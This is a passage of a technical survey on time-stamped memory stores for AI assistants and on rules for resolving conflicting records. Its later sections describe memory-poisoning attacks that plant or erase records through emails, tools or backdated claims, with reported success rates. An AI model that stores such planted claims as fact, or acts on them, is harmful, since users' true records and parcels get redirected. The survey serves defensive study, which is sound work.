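Zep builds its graph with Graphiti, an open-source engine that puts four dates on each edge. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how the engine handles a change. The application supplies a message and a reference time, usually the time it was sent. A language model extracts the facts and uses the reference time to turn phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates. A model then compares each new edge with existing edges of similar meaning. If two contradict each other and their valid times overlap, Graphiti sets the older edge's valid time to end when the new edge's begins.

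The field names below come from Zep's *Facts*, a documentation page, and the dates show what Dana's message of 10 March should produce.

| Field | Meaning | Leeds edge | Bristol edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid_at | When Zep infers that the fact became true | 5 January | 1 March |
| invalid_at | When Zep infers that it stopped being true | 1 March | empty |
| created_at | When Zep created the edge | 5 January | 10 March |
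| expired_at | When Zep marked the fact as invalidated | 10 March | empty |

The edge keeps its link to the original message. A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) also describes recording which messages invalidated a fact, so a developer can trace both where the fact came from and what ended it.

Graphiti uses one Leeds edge where the earlier table has two Leeds rows. This saves space but makes as-of queries harder. If a program applied the four comparisons directly to the Leeds edge, it would find no city for 5 March as known on 8 March, because the edge now ends on 1 March. The program has to check that expired_at is 10 March and ignore the end date, which the store didn't yet have on 8 March. For a question about February as known today, it must use the edge even though the edge has expired. The edge also has only one end-date field, so if Dana later says that she actually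 moved on 3 March, the store can't keep both the old end date and the new one.

Niksarli and Baheti's store has a different gap, because an update closes the old version's system time but leaves its valid time open. As they describe it, their assistant's search tool filters only on valid time, so a search for 5 March would match both Leeds and Bristol. Whether a store with four date columns gives correct answers therefore depends on how each operation fills the columns and how each query reads them.

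The dates are inferences. According to Zep's documentation, "Bob works at Acme" gets the message's date as its start date, while "Bob started working at Acme one week ago" gets a date one week earlier. If Dana had said on 10 March only that she lives in Bristol, the same rule would start the Bristol record and end the Leeds record on 10 March, nine days late. If she had meant it as a correction, the store would record a move that never happened.

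Plans are also hard to date. Zep used to give a statement about a future plan a future date, but its product-change note *More accurate fact validity dates* says the statement now counts as valid from the time someone made it. Dana's remark that she might try Cardiff next year is true today as a plan, and dating it to next year would make it look like a scheduled move.

An independent test suggests that the whole process often fails on difficult wording. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran Graphiti on 385 adversarial cases about replacing and forgetting memories, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the language model. Graphiti scored 24% on changes with a time qualifier, its best category, and 13% on replacements worded differently from the original. These scores may understate what Graphiti can do, because the test looks for particular wording and Graphiti returns rewritten facts. Stores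 that kept the raw text scored 82% to 100% on most categories. Losing a phrase still matters if the user later asks about it, but the low scores don't show how often Graphiti put the wrong end date on an edge.

### Separating the event from the state

A message can also establish a fact and mention an event that happened outside the period when that fact is true. Suppose Dana adds on 10 March that the removal van came on 28 February, the day before she moved in. *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a memory system that records these dates separately. The mention time is 10 March, the date of the conversation. The occurrence time is 28 February, when the van came. The validity of "Dana lives in Bristol" starts on 1 March and has no end date.

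When a new fact competes with an old one about the same subject and relation, SodaMem marks the old one as superseded and ends its validity at the time the new one takes effect. Graphiti ends validity by the same rule. SodaMem also requires a supporting passage for each extracted fact and rejects the fact if that passage does not occur in the conversation.

Mention time is easily confused with system time. The two are the same if the software processes a conversation straight away. If Dana connects an old email account in April 2026 and the assistant imports a message from 2023, the mention time is in 2023 and the system time is in April 2026. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a gap is normal for an assistant that reads people's files, and give the example of a photograph taken in 2023 and imported in 2024.

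Storing validity and occurrence time separately also lets the search treat them differently. People misremember when things happened, and may say "two months ago" about something that took place three months ago. Wan and colleagues therefore move a fact up the ranking if its occurrence time matches the question, but don't exclude it for a mismatch alone. They do exclude a fact if its known validity doesn't fit the period in the question.

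Strict date filtering can cause a search to miss answers. In a small test by Niksarli and Baheti, on eight LongMemEval questions about the order or timing of events, ordinary search found the answer five times and date-filtered search found it three times. They attribute the difference to their search method, which collects 100 candidates from the full history before applying the dates, so old versions crowd out the answer.

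SodaMem correctly answered a median of 90.6% of LongMemEval's 500 questions across three runs, and 92.8% in the best run. The same model wrote and graded the answers, and Wan and colleagues did not test how much the three dates contributed to the score.

### Showing old values to the model

A complete history can still confuse the model that reads it. Spencer tested questions about earlier values, such as where a user lived before the current address, running each one three times. The model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 when the history was stored as versioned edges with both clocks, and 79 when it was written as prose inside the current record.

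Spencer's explanation is that retrieving the superseded edges puts outdated values back in front of the answering model. For Dana, the versioned form would supply two statements, one placing her in Leeds from January to March and one placing her in Bristol since. The prose form would supply one statement, that she lives in Bristol and lived in Leeds until 1 March. The model has to compare date ranges in the versioned form to identify which statement is current, while the prose form makes the order explicit. The explanation fits Poikarayil and colleagues' finding that adding an obsolete version of a fact sharply reduced accuracy.

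The gap is only seven answers, and the format may not account for all of it, because the complete memory systems in Spencer's comparison also differed in how they wrote and retrieved records. The answering model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might handle the date ranges without trouble. The result concerns the format given to the model, not the format used for storage, so a system can store dated rows and turn them into a sentence when a question arrives. Zep currently supplies facts with their date ranges attached, which is closer to the form that did worse.

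### Who sets each clock

The sender of the Hull email can choose any valid time, because a store takes that date from the message. The email could say that Dana moved on 15 March or that she has lived in Hull since 5 January. The earlier date would do more damage. In *TGMS*, a new assertion cuts its valid time out of every earlier record of the same fact that it overlaps. If a memory manager used this operation for the backdated email, it would remove both Leeds and Bristol from Dana's current history, and the assistant would put Hull on the February form as well. The resulting rows would have the same pattern as those from an honest correction.

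The sender cannot choose the system time if the store stamps it from its own clock. In Snodgrass and Ahn's scheme, valid times can be corrected, but nobody can change a transaction time once it is in the database. The rows show that the store held nothing about Hull before 20 March, however far back the email dates the move. Someone who suspects an attack can query what the store held on 19 March about where Dana lived on 18 March, and get Bristol.

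This protection disappears if the store lets outside software set its system time. Zep's *Add Fact Triple*, the documentation for an older interface, lists created_at and expired_at among the values the calling software could supply, and describes created_at as the timestamp of the message. The sender's side writes the date in an email's header, so an application that copied that date into created_at would have let an attacker set both clocks.

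The same interface used to let the caller choose the new fact's identifier. Zep now ignores that value because a chosen identifier could overwrite an unrelated fact. Such a write could also replace the old fact's dates, so they could not be used to trace the change.

Even a reliable system time is weak evidence about which claim is true. Dana reported her move nine days after it happened, and the email arrived five days after the date of the move it invented, so the delay doesn't show which claim is the attack. A claim about a change several years ago might look odd, but people do mention old facts late, and imported files contain many of them. According to Zep's documentation, the validity fields do not establish that a fact is true.

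The designs differ in how much weight they give the later record. Rasmussen and colleagues write that Graphiti consistently gives priority to new information. Cheng and colleagues use the date of arrival only to break ties, reasoning that a later date shows when the system learned something, not whether it is correct. Under Graphiti's rule, if the system accepted the Hull email, Dana's next parcel would go to Hull, and the Bristol record would be kept but not used. If Dana really had moved on 15 March and a friend had written the email, rows 4 and 5 would be exactly the same.

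## Which rule decides what replaces what?

A store with two clocks can keep Leeds, Bristol and Hull, but a parcel needs one address, so the memory manager must follow some rule for choosing among them. *TOKI*, a 2026 paper that treats contradictions in memory as a database problem, finds four such rules in production systems:

- Last-writer-wins keeps the record that reached the store most recently.
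- Evidence-weighted choice keeps the record with the higher confidence score, a number from 0 to 1.
- Waiting for confirmation leaves the choice to someone outside the memory system.
- A policy per type of fact applies a decision that somebody wrote in advance for facts of that kind.

Each rule compares two contradictory records and returns a winner and an audit row. The audit row preserves the losing record but does not appear in normal searches.

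### One medication record under four rules

In the paper's example, a record lists Alice's medication as penicillin, valid from March. On 15 April, another writer adds a record that lists it as amoxicillin.

Last-writer-wins keeps amoxicillin. The rule takes little computation because it compares only when each record arrived, which is its system time. The age of the information doesn't affect the result. If the amoxicillin record came from a 2019 letter that Alice had just scanned, and the letter gave no end date, the rule would still keep it over her current prescription.

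Evidence-weighted choice compares the two records' confidence scores and uses arrival time only to break a tie. If the penicillin record came from a pharmacy and scores 0.9, while the amoxicillin record came from a passing remark and scores 0.6, the rule keeps penicillin. The rule needs scores that mean the same thing for every source, and it does not check them. If a language model assigns high scores to anything worded with confidence, the rule will favour confidently worded records.

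When the rule is to wait for confirmation, the system asks a clinician and changes nothing until the answer arrives. This works only if the person asked knows the answer and replies. The paper also allows another software agent to answer, which offers less protection if that agent has read the same documents. Each question takes someone's attention, so a system can't ask about every change.

With a separate policy for each type of fact, the software would check changes to medication against a formulary, a list of the medicines that a health service has approved. The software must recognise that the record is about medication, and the policy must cover the case. A formulary shows only what doctors may prescribe, so the software could pick the approved drug when Alice is taking the other one. For a home address, the policy might specify which sources can change it.

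Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so a clinician might say the second record only makes the first more precise. None of the four rules allows for that answer, because each requires choosing one record over the other.

The published design also doesn't specify who chooses the rule. The software reads the rule's name from a field on the incoming record, so the application has to fill in that field itself. If text in the Hull email could influence the field, the sender could select last-writer-wins for an address that would normally require confirmation.

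### Three failures while writing

*TOKI* mainly covers what can go wrong after a system adopts one of these rules. It names three failures, all of which can happen without an attacker.

First, a language model acting as judge may give different answers for the same two records, choosing Bristol today and Leeds tomorrow. If the software crashes partway through a write, it may have to run the judge again, and some systems run the judge every time they retrieve the records.

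Another failure comes from two programs working at once. Suppose the store holds Bristol with a score of 0.8 and York, the manager's earlier mistake, with 0.7. One program reads both records and writes "Dana lives in Bristol" into a summary, while the other reads both and lowers Bristol's score to 0.5. They write to different places, so the database detects no clash and accepts both changes. The summary now gives Bristol, although York has the higher score.

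The remaining failure is losing the overwritten record. If the manager deletes Leeds when it writes Bristol, nobody can later check what Bristol replaced or restore Leeds after a mistake. The paper's remedy is the audit row, which holds both values, their combined provenance, the name of the rule and the time of the decision.

Databases already have settings that control how much simultaneous writes can interfere with each other. The paper tested them on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with up to 16 programs writing at once. Under the "read committed" setting, in every run with two or more writers, a program replaced another's new value without having read it. Stricter settings prevented this by cancelling all but one of the competing writes, or 15 out of 16 in the largest test. Only the strictest, "serializable", also prevented the kind of clash in the Bristol and York example. It guarantees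 a result that the programs could have produced by running one after another. Programs still have to retry cancelled writes, or a true update may be lost.

### Why the judge's verdict needs a log

The risk that a judge will contradict itself follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that it picks the new value for a given pair of records. If two calls are independent, the probability that they disagree is

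p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

A judge that picks Bristol 90% of the time will give different verdicts in 18% of pairs of calls. This rate peaks at 50% for a judge equally likely to pick either city, and is zero only for a judge that always picks the same one.

*TOKI* requires the software to log the verdict before it changes the memory. Each log entry has a key that combines the records the judge read with the prompt, random seed, model version, temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and tool output. If the same question comes up again, the software reads the logged verdict instead of calling the judge again.

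The paper proves that some such mechanism is necessary. If a judge can return different verdicts on the same input, and nothing forces the software to reuse the first, the software can process the same history twice and get different winners. A cache would also work if it guaranteed reuse.

In a test with a real model as judge, the version with a log never changed its verdict in 245 repeated pairs. Five versions without a log changed it in 17% to 20% of pairs on average. Four of those five imitated the designs of commercial or open-source memory systems but shared one judge, so the figures don't measure the products' own error rates.

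A log makes a verdict repeatable even when it is wrong, so if the judge accepts the Hull email, the log will return Hull every time. The log also can't keep a verdict the same when a developer rewords the prompt, because the new wording creates a new key. In a separate test, in which models graded partly correct answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the prompt wording or temperature for 46 of 75 items. Wording alone accounted for 42 of these, and temperature alone for none.

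### How eight systems compare

The paper checked eight systems for the three failures, partly by reading their published logic and partly by running their code. Letta stores memory in versioned blocks, MIRIX is another agent memory system, and WorldDB is a database design that resolves contradictions without a language model.

| System | Judge may reverse its verdict | Simultaneous changes may corrupt a fact | Overwritten record may be lost |
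|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, version 2 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |
| Mem0, version 3 | Yes | Yes by design, no when run | Yes |
| Graphiti | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| Letta | Does not apply | Yes by design, not testable when run | Yes |
| Zep | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| MIRIX | Yes | Yes | Not assessed |
| WorldDB | No | No | No |
| *TOKI* | No | No | No |

The last column applies a strict standard. Graphiti gets a "yes" even though it keeps the old edge and its dates, because the edge has no field that identifies its replacement. Anyone looking for Dana's Leeds record could still find it in Graphiti, whereas version 2 of Mem0 deletes the losing record.

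The "yes" entries for reversed verdicts also come from reading the systems' designs or from another group's evaluation. The tests that ran the systems' code used a stand-in judge that always gave the same answer, so they could not have caught a reversal. WorldDB had no public code to run. The paper itself defined the three failures it tested for, so its own system's clean row is unsurprising.

The paper also cites the best score on STALE as evidence, but STALE doesn't test whether a judge gives the same verdict twice.

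The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the system to measure its effect, vary in how much evidence they provide. Adding the audit row raised accuracy by 86 percentage points on 50 questions from LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, but the comparison targeted the failure the row addresses. Holding the judge's verdicts fixed changed nothing on 100 LongMemEval questions, because that set-up had no repeated verdicts to compare. On 1,444 LoCoMo questions, the system answered 54.0% correctly with its memory and 4.8% without it. Almost any memory that works should beat none, so this result provides little evidence about the choice of rule.

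Another ablation does compare the four rules, using 50 simulated trials for each combination of rule and failure.

| Rule | Judge reverses its verdict | Simultaneous changes | Lost record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-writer-wins | 8% | 24% | 8% |
| Evidence-weighted choice | 46% | 88% | 60% |
| Waiting for confirmation | 94% | 40% | 64% |
| Policy per type of fact | 62% | 52% | 98% |

The percentages show accuracy. Last-writer-wins did worst on all three failures, and no single rule did best on more than one. The trials matched each failure with a rule meant to handle it, so the results mostly confirm that the rules work as designed.

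The paper also compared its system with three others on 50 LoCoMo questions each, but acknowledges that the comparison is weak. Its system scored 2% against 6% for Mem0, 4% against 12% for Graphiti, and 6% against 4% for Zep. All three differences could be due to chance. With so few questions, the test had only a 42% chance of detecting a true gap of five percentage points. The systems also differed in how they searched and which models they used. The paper claims no advantage in answering questions, and its experiments cover write-time failures, not hostile messages.

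### A change needs no winner

When two records are true of different times, replacing one with the other is a mistake. The published write path ends the replaced record's system time but leaves its valid time unchanged. If Bristol replaces Leeds on 10 March, the store has a current record for Bristol from 1 March and none for February. The assistant could recover Leeds from the history, but an ordinary query for Dana's February address would return nothing.

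Marking the Leeds record as valid only until 1 March, before applying any rule, removes the contradiction and avoids this gap. A rule that picks one record over the other suits a correction, where one record was wrong all along.

The two cases are Katsuno and Mendelzon's update and revision. Their chapter in Gärdenfors's collection argues that no single set of requirements suits both.

Their account uses possible worlds, the different ways things might be given what the agent knows. In the example, the table holds either a book or a magazine, so there are two such worlds. A revision with "there is a book on the table" discards the world that has only a magazine. An update changes each world as little as possible so that it has a book on the table. The world with only a magazine becomes one with both, so the magazine may still be there.

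However, both operations accept the new statement. Katsuno and Mendelzon's requirements for an update say that the updated knowledge base must imply it. A memory manager that correctly reads the Hull email as reporting a move rather than a correction would therefore write a well-formed update recording a move that never happened.

### Why strangers break the success postulate

The requirement to accept new information is the Success rule of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose theory is known as AGM after their initials. If K is the set of things an agent believes and K∗p is that set after revision by a statement p, the success postulate is

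p ∈ K∗p.

The standard construction has two steps, K∗p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first gives up enough beliefs that K no longer implies "not p", and then adds p. If K contains "Dana lives in Bristol" and "Dana has one home", the Hull statement forces the agent to give up at least one of them. The theory gives considerable guidance on which old belief to give up, but it always requires the agent to accept the new statement.

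The success postulate, which requires accepting any new information, makes sense if new evidence is always more reliable than existing beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision. Logicians usually worry that a reasonable agent might find some statements too implausible to accept.

The success postulate creates a more basic problem when strangers can write to the memory, because anyone who can submit a statement can add it as long as it is not self-contradictory. Since the result must also be consistent, the same person can remove a true record by submitting something incompatible with it. A widely discussed postulate for repeated revision makes this worse by requiring that, if q contradicts p, revising by p and then by q gives the same beliefs as revising by q alone. So if someone contradicts Dana's message with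 a later one, the resulting beliefs are the same as if she had never sent hers.

Another limit of AGM, which Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, is that its revised beliefs include p and what follows from it, but not the fact that someone reported p. A memory manager needs statements about what was reported. For example, the assistant can safely accept the true statement "An email of 20 March states that Dana moved to Hull", but inferring "Dana lives in Hull" from it is dangerous.

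Theories of non-prioritised revision drop success, so an agent may reject new information. Hansson, in *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision*, reviews this family of theories, and several of them resemble the rules that memory systems use:

- In semi-revision, the agent accepts a contradictory statement only if it has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs it would displace. Evidence-weighted choice does this with confidence scores.
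- In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, some core beliefs are immune, and the agent rejects anything that conflicts with them. A policy could protect a date of birth in this way. If it protected a home address, the record would become stale the next time the user moved.
- Credibility-limited revision, the approach with the set C of credible statements, resembles waiting for confirmation, in which a person decides case by case what belongs in C.
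- In selective revision, the agent may accept part of a statement. If Dana says she moved to Bristol on 1 March but her lease starts on 3 March, the assistant could record the move and leave the exact date open.

Last-writer-wins has no counterpart in this list, because it always satisfies success.

Each of these theories depends on a judgement that it does not supply. Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM needs a ranking of beliefs but gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users or data. Non-prioritised revision has the same gap, because someone still has to assign the epistemic value or choose the core beliefs.

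### Where each rule fails

Every rule relies on some piece of information. A false input defeats the rule by supplying it, and a true update that lacks it is likely to fail. In the table, "tested" means an experiment has shown the effect or a closely related one, and "reasoning" means the entry is inferred from how the rule works.

The related experiments did not involve attackers. On FactConsolidation, for instance, Pakhomov and Nijkamp's keep-the-latest rule usually returned the invented fact, as the test required. The overwritten allergy in Spencer's paper shows how a policy can handle a stored fact incorrectly.

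| Rule | False input that defeats it | Basis | True update it is likely to miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-writer-wins | Any false statement that arrives last, such as the Hull email | Tested with invented facts | One that another program overwrites at the same moment | Tested on PostgreSQL |
| Evidence-weighted choice | A false statement with a high confidence score, such as a forged letter from a bank | Reasoning | A casual remark such as "it's Bristol now", set against a well-supported old address | Reasoning |
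| Waiting for confirmation | A false change that the user approves without reading, or that another misled agent approves | Reasoning | A real move, if nobody answers the question | Reasoning |
| Policy per type of fact | A false change that the software files under a type with a lenient policy | Misfiling tested, attack by reasoning | A real change to a fact that the policy treats as permanent, such as a legal name | Reasoning |

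## How do attackers replace or erase a true memory through updates?

An attacker can get Dana's parcel sent to Hull instead of her home in Bristol in four ways, each of which leaves different traces. The memory manager may rewrite, end or delete the record of her Bristol address, or the record may survive while the model relies on a false one stored beside it.

| Outcome | What happens to the Bristol record | What remains as evidence |
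|---|---|---|
| Replaced | The manager changes its text to Hull | The same record with a new value; the old value survives only if the store keeps versions |
| Retired | The manager gives it an end date or marks it as superseded | The Bristol record with its end date, and sometimes a link to its successor |
| Deleted | The manager removes it | A gap, unless a log or backup holds the old record |
| Outcompeted | Nothing, and it still counts as current | Two current home addresses, and perhaps a log of which one the model received |

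The difference matters when checking a memory store after an attack. A search for false records would miss an attack that deleted Bristol without replacing it, and a search for recently ended records would miss a false address added alongside the true one.

### Weak points along the update path

Extraction often drops the source of a statement. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, trace this partly to the language model, which receives messages, web pages and emails as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell where each part came from. The assistant can therefore store someone else's claim about what the user wants as if the user had said it. For example, if an email attributes a seat preference to Dana, the resulting record could look the same as one made from her own words.

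Key matching then links the false statement to the right record, so the sender can target Dana's current address without knowing it. MemStrata would then retire the Bristol address. Other stores keep both values, and the false one competes with the true one at retrieval.

*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested that second case on Mem0's graph memory, in a store shared by several users where the attacker had only an ordinary account. The attacker's false value had the same entity and relation type as the true one, and the memory layer left the conflict unresolved. When another user later asked a related question, the agent gave the attacker's answer 93.8% of the time on average across medical research, shopping and tool-use tasks. The original Mem0 paper describes a conflict check that marks outdated links as invalid, so this result suggests that the check is unreliable. The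 rate may not carry over to Dana's assistant, where a stranger has no account and must reach the memory through an email or a web page.

An invented date can help a false statement outrank a true one. If the store ranks records by the latest start date, a false move dated after Dana's last real move ranks above it. A date far in the future could also outrank her next true update, unless the store ignores records until their start date has passed. This is inferred from the ranking rule, and none of the experiments below isolates the effect of an invented date.

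A claimed change can remove a record without supplying a new value. Mem0's original design deletes contradicted records, so a statement that Dana has left Bristol might leave her with no stored home. In a design that retires records, the same statement would add an end date to the Bristol record. Systems that infer unstated changes, such as CUPMem, may be easier to fool this way because they are built to retire records based on a hint. Mem0's current add-only interface prevents automatic deletion, but a false address can still compete with the true one.

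Merging is harder to notice because the true part of the record stays true. An UPDATE that adds detail might turn "Dana lives in Bristol" into "Dana lives in Bristol and receives parcels in Hull". Anyone checking this against what Dana said would find that Bristol matches, and the false half would seem as old and reliable as the true half. In A-MEM, a research system that stores memories as linked notes, a new note can trigger changes to the descriptions of older ones. Summaries carry a similar risk. In PASB, a test described by Lin and colleagues, stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

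An attacker can erase a true memory from a fixed-length history by writing to it repeatedly. Suppose the store keeps the five most recent versions of each record. After one hostile write, the true value, Bristol, is the second-newest version and is easy to restore, but after five, only false versions remain. Lin and colleagues warn that discarding records by age or use may also keep hostile entries while dropping legitimate ones, though they do not measure this.

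A size limit can have the same effect as a version limit. Dash and colleagues point out that outside text counts towards the size at which an agent condenses its history, so a sender can influence when this happens and ensure that hostile text is present. The model that condenses the history also tends to treat repeated text as important.

### What ER-MIA tested

In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe three points where an attacker could exploit Mem0's original design. Extraction can turn hostile text into a lasting record. An attacker can also steer the model that chooses between adding, updating and deleting, so that it stores harmful records or removes correct ones. Because retrieval depends on similarity, a false record can reach the answering model alongside an intact true one.

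In their experiments, the researchers used the long conversations in LoCoMo and added false records to Mem0 and A-MEM after the true ones were in place. In one setting, the attacker had seen past conversations and wrote text resembling the stored memories. In the other, the attacker knew which questions would be asked and planted a false answer to each. The researchers then measured F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The table shows how much F1 fell compared with the same system without an attack, with Llama 3.2 3B as the model.

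| What the attacker added | Mem0 | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|
| A forceful instruction to deny the fact | −71.5% | −27.1% |
| A claim that no information exists | −72.9% | −13.9% |
| A contradiction of the fact | −50.1% | −10.1% |
| The words of the true record in random order | −38.4% | −6.3% |
| One false answer for each question | −44.1% | −40.2% |

Combining two kinds of text cut Mem0's overall score from 23.6 to 2.9 with Llama 3.2 3B. That model is very small and the starting score was already low, but Mem0's score fell similarly with two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-oss 20B. Planting one answer per question lowered both memory systems' scores by 46% to 52%.

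The row for shuffled words is the most puzzling because scrambled text contains no false claims, yet Mem0 lost more than a third of its score. The scrambled records may have taken up places among the ten that Mem0 retrieves for each question, or Mem0's manager may have rewritten or deleted true records while processing the scrambled ones. Piehl and colleagues suggest that the update step, which can modify or delete clean memories, contributes to Mem0's greater vulnerability. A-MEM never deletes a note and lost only 6%, which fits that explanation. However, A-MEM also organises its notes differently, and the researchers did not count how many true records survived in either system.

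Retrieving more records did not help against the attack. Raising the number from 10 to 30 improved Mem0's score from 23.6 to 25.6 without an attack, but lowered it from 11.3 to 10.4 when the store contained contradictions. Retrieving more records gives both true and false ones a better chance of reaching the model.

In the study's worked example, at least, the attack left the true record unchanged but kept it out of the model's answer. The store held the date on which a woman named Gina launched an advertising campaign. The search returned that record together with a planted one denying the campaign, and the model answered that it had no information about a launch.

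### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues studied a more limited attacker, who cannot read the memory, edit it or write as the user. The attacker controls only outside material, such as a document or an email. They identified four ways in which agents write to memory:

- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy to save useful information;
- the condensing of a long history;
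- the conversion of a completed task into a reusable procedure.

They then found nine weaknesses in models, prompts and system design, and sorted the attacks that exploit them into six classes. Their test, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases. In each case, an agent carries out an ordinary task involving hostile material, and a language model then checks whether the intended false entry is in memory. If it is, a new session tests whether the entry affects the agent's behaviour.

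The researchers ran the test on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored" is the share of cases in which the false entry reached memory, and "used" is the share of stored entries that later affected behaviour.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember, including text framed as a user preference | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
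| Command that waits for the user to give an ordinary "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claims that survive condensing | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact that looks worth saving | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Hostile step in a reusable procedure | – | – | 58% | 62% |

OpenClaw does not create procedures in this way, so the last class does not apply to it. The chance that the whole attack works is the product of the two figures, because "used" counts only entries that reached memory. For the command that waits for a "yes", that chance is about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on Hermes.

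Most of the gap comes from how freely each agent uses its memory. Hermes saves more readily, condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, and copies it into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. The features that make Hermes more likely to remember Dana's move without being asked also make it easier to poison.

The Hull email would belong to the fourth class because it states a plausible fact and gives no command. Such text is hard to filter out. PromptArmor, the best of four existing detectors for hostile instructions, caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation but only about 43% of those that read like ordinary content.

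The test has some artificial features. In part of it, the agent receives the hostile material directly, labeled as external data, instead of having to fetch it. Using one model for both agents makes the comparison fairer but does not show how other models would behave. The check covers only whether the false entry is present, so the result would be the same whether Hermes replaced Bristol with Hull or stored both.

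### Adding a false record or losing a true one

In these studies, "overwrite" does not always mean that the true record is erased. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of its three levels of attack as a "direct overwrite" of a fact, preference, instruction or state. However, the test fills the store with true background records and then adds the false one, and both are available when the agent searches for an answer.

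Across 1,227 cases, ten models and three kinds of store, the agents followed the false memory 62.6% of the time without any defence, and 45.4% of the time at the simplest level. False text did more damage when it came through a tool or another agent than through the user's messages. Stores that split text into separate facts were harder to corrupt than stores that kept it whole.

The researchers then removed the false record from the retrieved material and asked the agents again. At the simplest level, 95.7% of the corrupted answers became correct. The true information must still have been available in nearly all of those cases, since the agents would otherwise have had nothing to answer from. This means the false record outcompeted the true one rather than overwriting it.

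A check that compared each new record with existing memory reduced the rate at the simplest level from 45.4% to 4.8%. However, the clean runs contained only the background records and no later changes, so it is unclear from this test whether the check would also have rejected Dana's real move to Bristol.

Other studies also count attacks as successful whether or not a true record is lost. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses WhisperBench, a test of unnoticed memory writes through email. It reports success in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026) describes "inserting or overwriting" memories but does not report the two separately. False memories changed 82 of the study's 1,064 multiple-choice answers, about 8%,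 counting every changed answer whether or not the original was right.

| Study | What counted as a successful attack | What it shows about the true record |
|---|---|---|
| Piehl and colleagues | A lower answer score | Survived in the worked example; losses not counted |
| Luo and colleagues | The agent gives the attacker's answer | Remained beside the false one |
| Gao and colleagues | The agent follows the false memory | Remained available in most cases |
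| Dash and colleagues | The false entry is in memory | Success did not require its loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent stores the false memory unnoticed and later acts on it | Success did not require its loss |
| Sakib and Das | The agent changes its answer | Adding and overwriting not separated |
| Zhao and colleagues | A false record is among those selected for the answer | The attack rate does not count losses |

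None of these results measures how often an attacker gets a memory manager to replace, retire or delete a true record. The risk is still well founded, because a false statement that passes as a real change should affect the record in the same way. To measure the rate, researchers would have to check whether each true record was unchanged, replaced, retired or deleted after the attack.

The nearest direct measurement of deletion concerns users' own requests. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six memory systems 135 requests to forget something. No system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of them, and most satisfied none. These results don't imply that hostile deletions would usually fail, because a request passed only if the system met demanding conditions, including removing the information and leaving unrelated memories intact. An attacker needs much less.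 A parcel can go astray once the main address record stops appearing in searches, even if an old summary still mentions Bristol.

An attacker can also bypass the memory manager. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the harm a malicious tool can do once a user has installed it and an agent runs it. The tool has the agent's access to the computer, so it can delete the memory files or individual entries in the memory database. No rule about contradictions would stop this, because the manager never receives a statement to check. Any version history kept in the same files could also be lost.

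### Reported incidents

All the attack rates above come from laboratory tests. Dash and colleagues also cite three reports as real-world incidents: Johann Rehberger on Google's Gemini (2025), Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on Amazon Bedrock (2025), and Microsoft's Defender security researchers on Microsoft Azure (2026). They mention them in one sentence and do not distinguish harm to users from demonstrations by security researchers. Their account supports the view that memory poisoning affects commercial products, but it does not establish that an attacker has replaced or erased a real user's true memory.

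## What evidence separates a real change from a hostile one?

Dana's message about Bristol and the stranger's email about Hull read almost the same, so the memory manager needs evidence beyond the wording. It can check who made the statement and how it arrived, how often such facts change, whether other facts fit the claim, and who would gain from a false claim. Each signal can make a claim more or less likely, but none is conclusive.

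### How little the wording reveals

Many filters look for instructions to the assistant, and the Hull email contains none. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a filter on plain false claims, using a memory system made by the author's own company. For each of 120 LongMemEval questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that repeated one false answer in ordinary conversation. One false answer was that the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number is 20.

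The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it let through all 360 false records. These records made up about 1.2% of the store and cut the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A better filter would probably not have helped, because only the number in the playlist record is wrong. To reject the record, the filter would need the correct number to compare it against.

A confident tone is no better as a guide. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and shifts those probabilities more when a statement seems reliable. A language model rates reliability from the phrasing, so "confirmed" raises the rating and "maybe" lowers it. Singh tested this on 60 invented scenarios of five kinds. In four of them, confident statements tended to be true, and the system always chose the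 current value, while last-writer-wins chose it 67% of the time on average. In the fifth, the true value was hedged and the false one was stated confidently, and the system was wrong every time.

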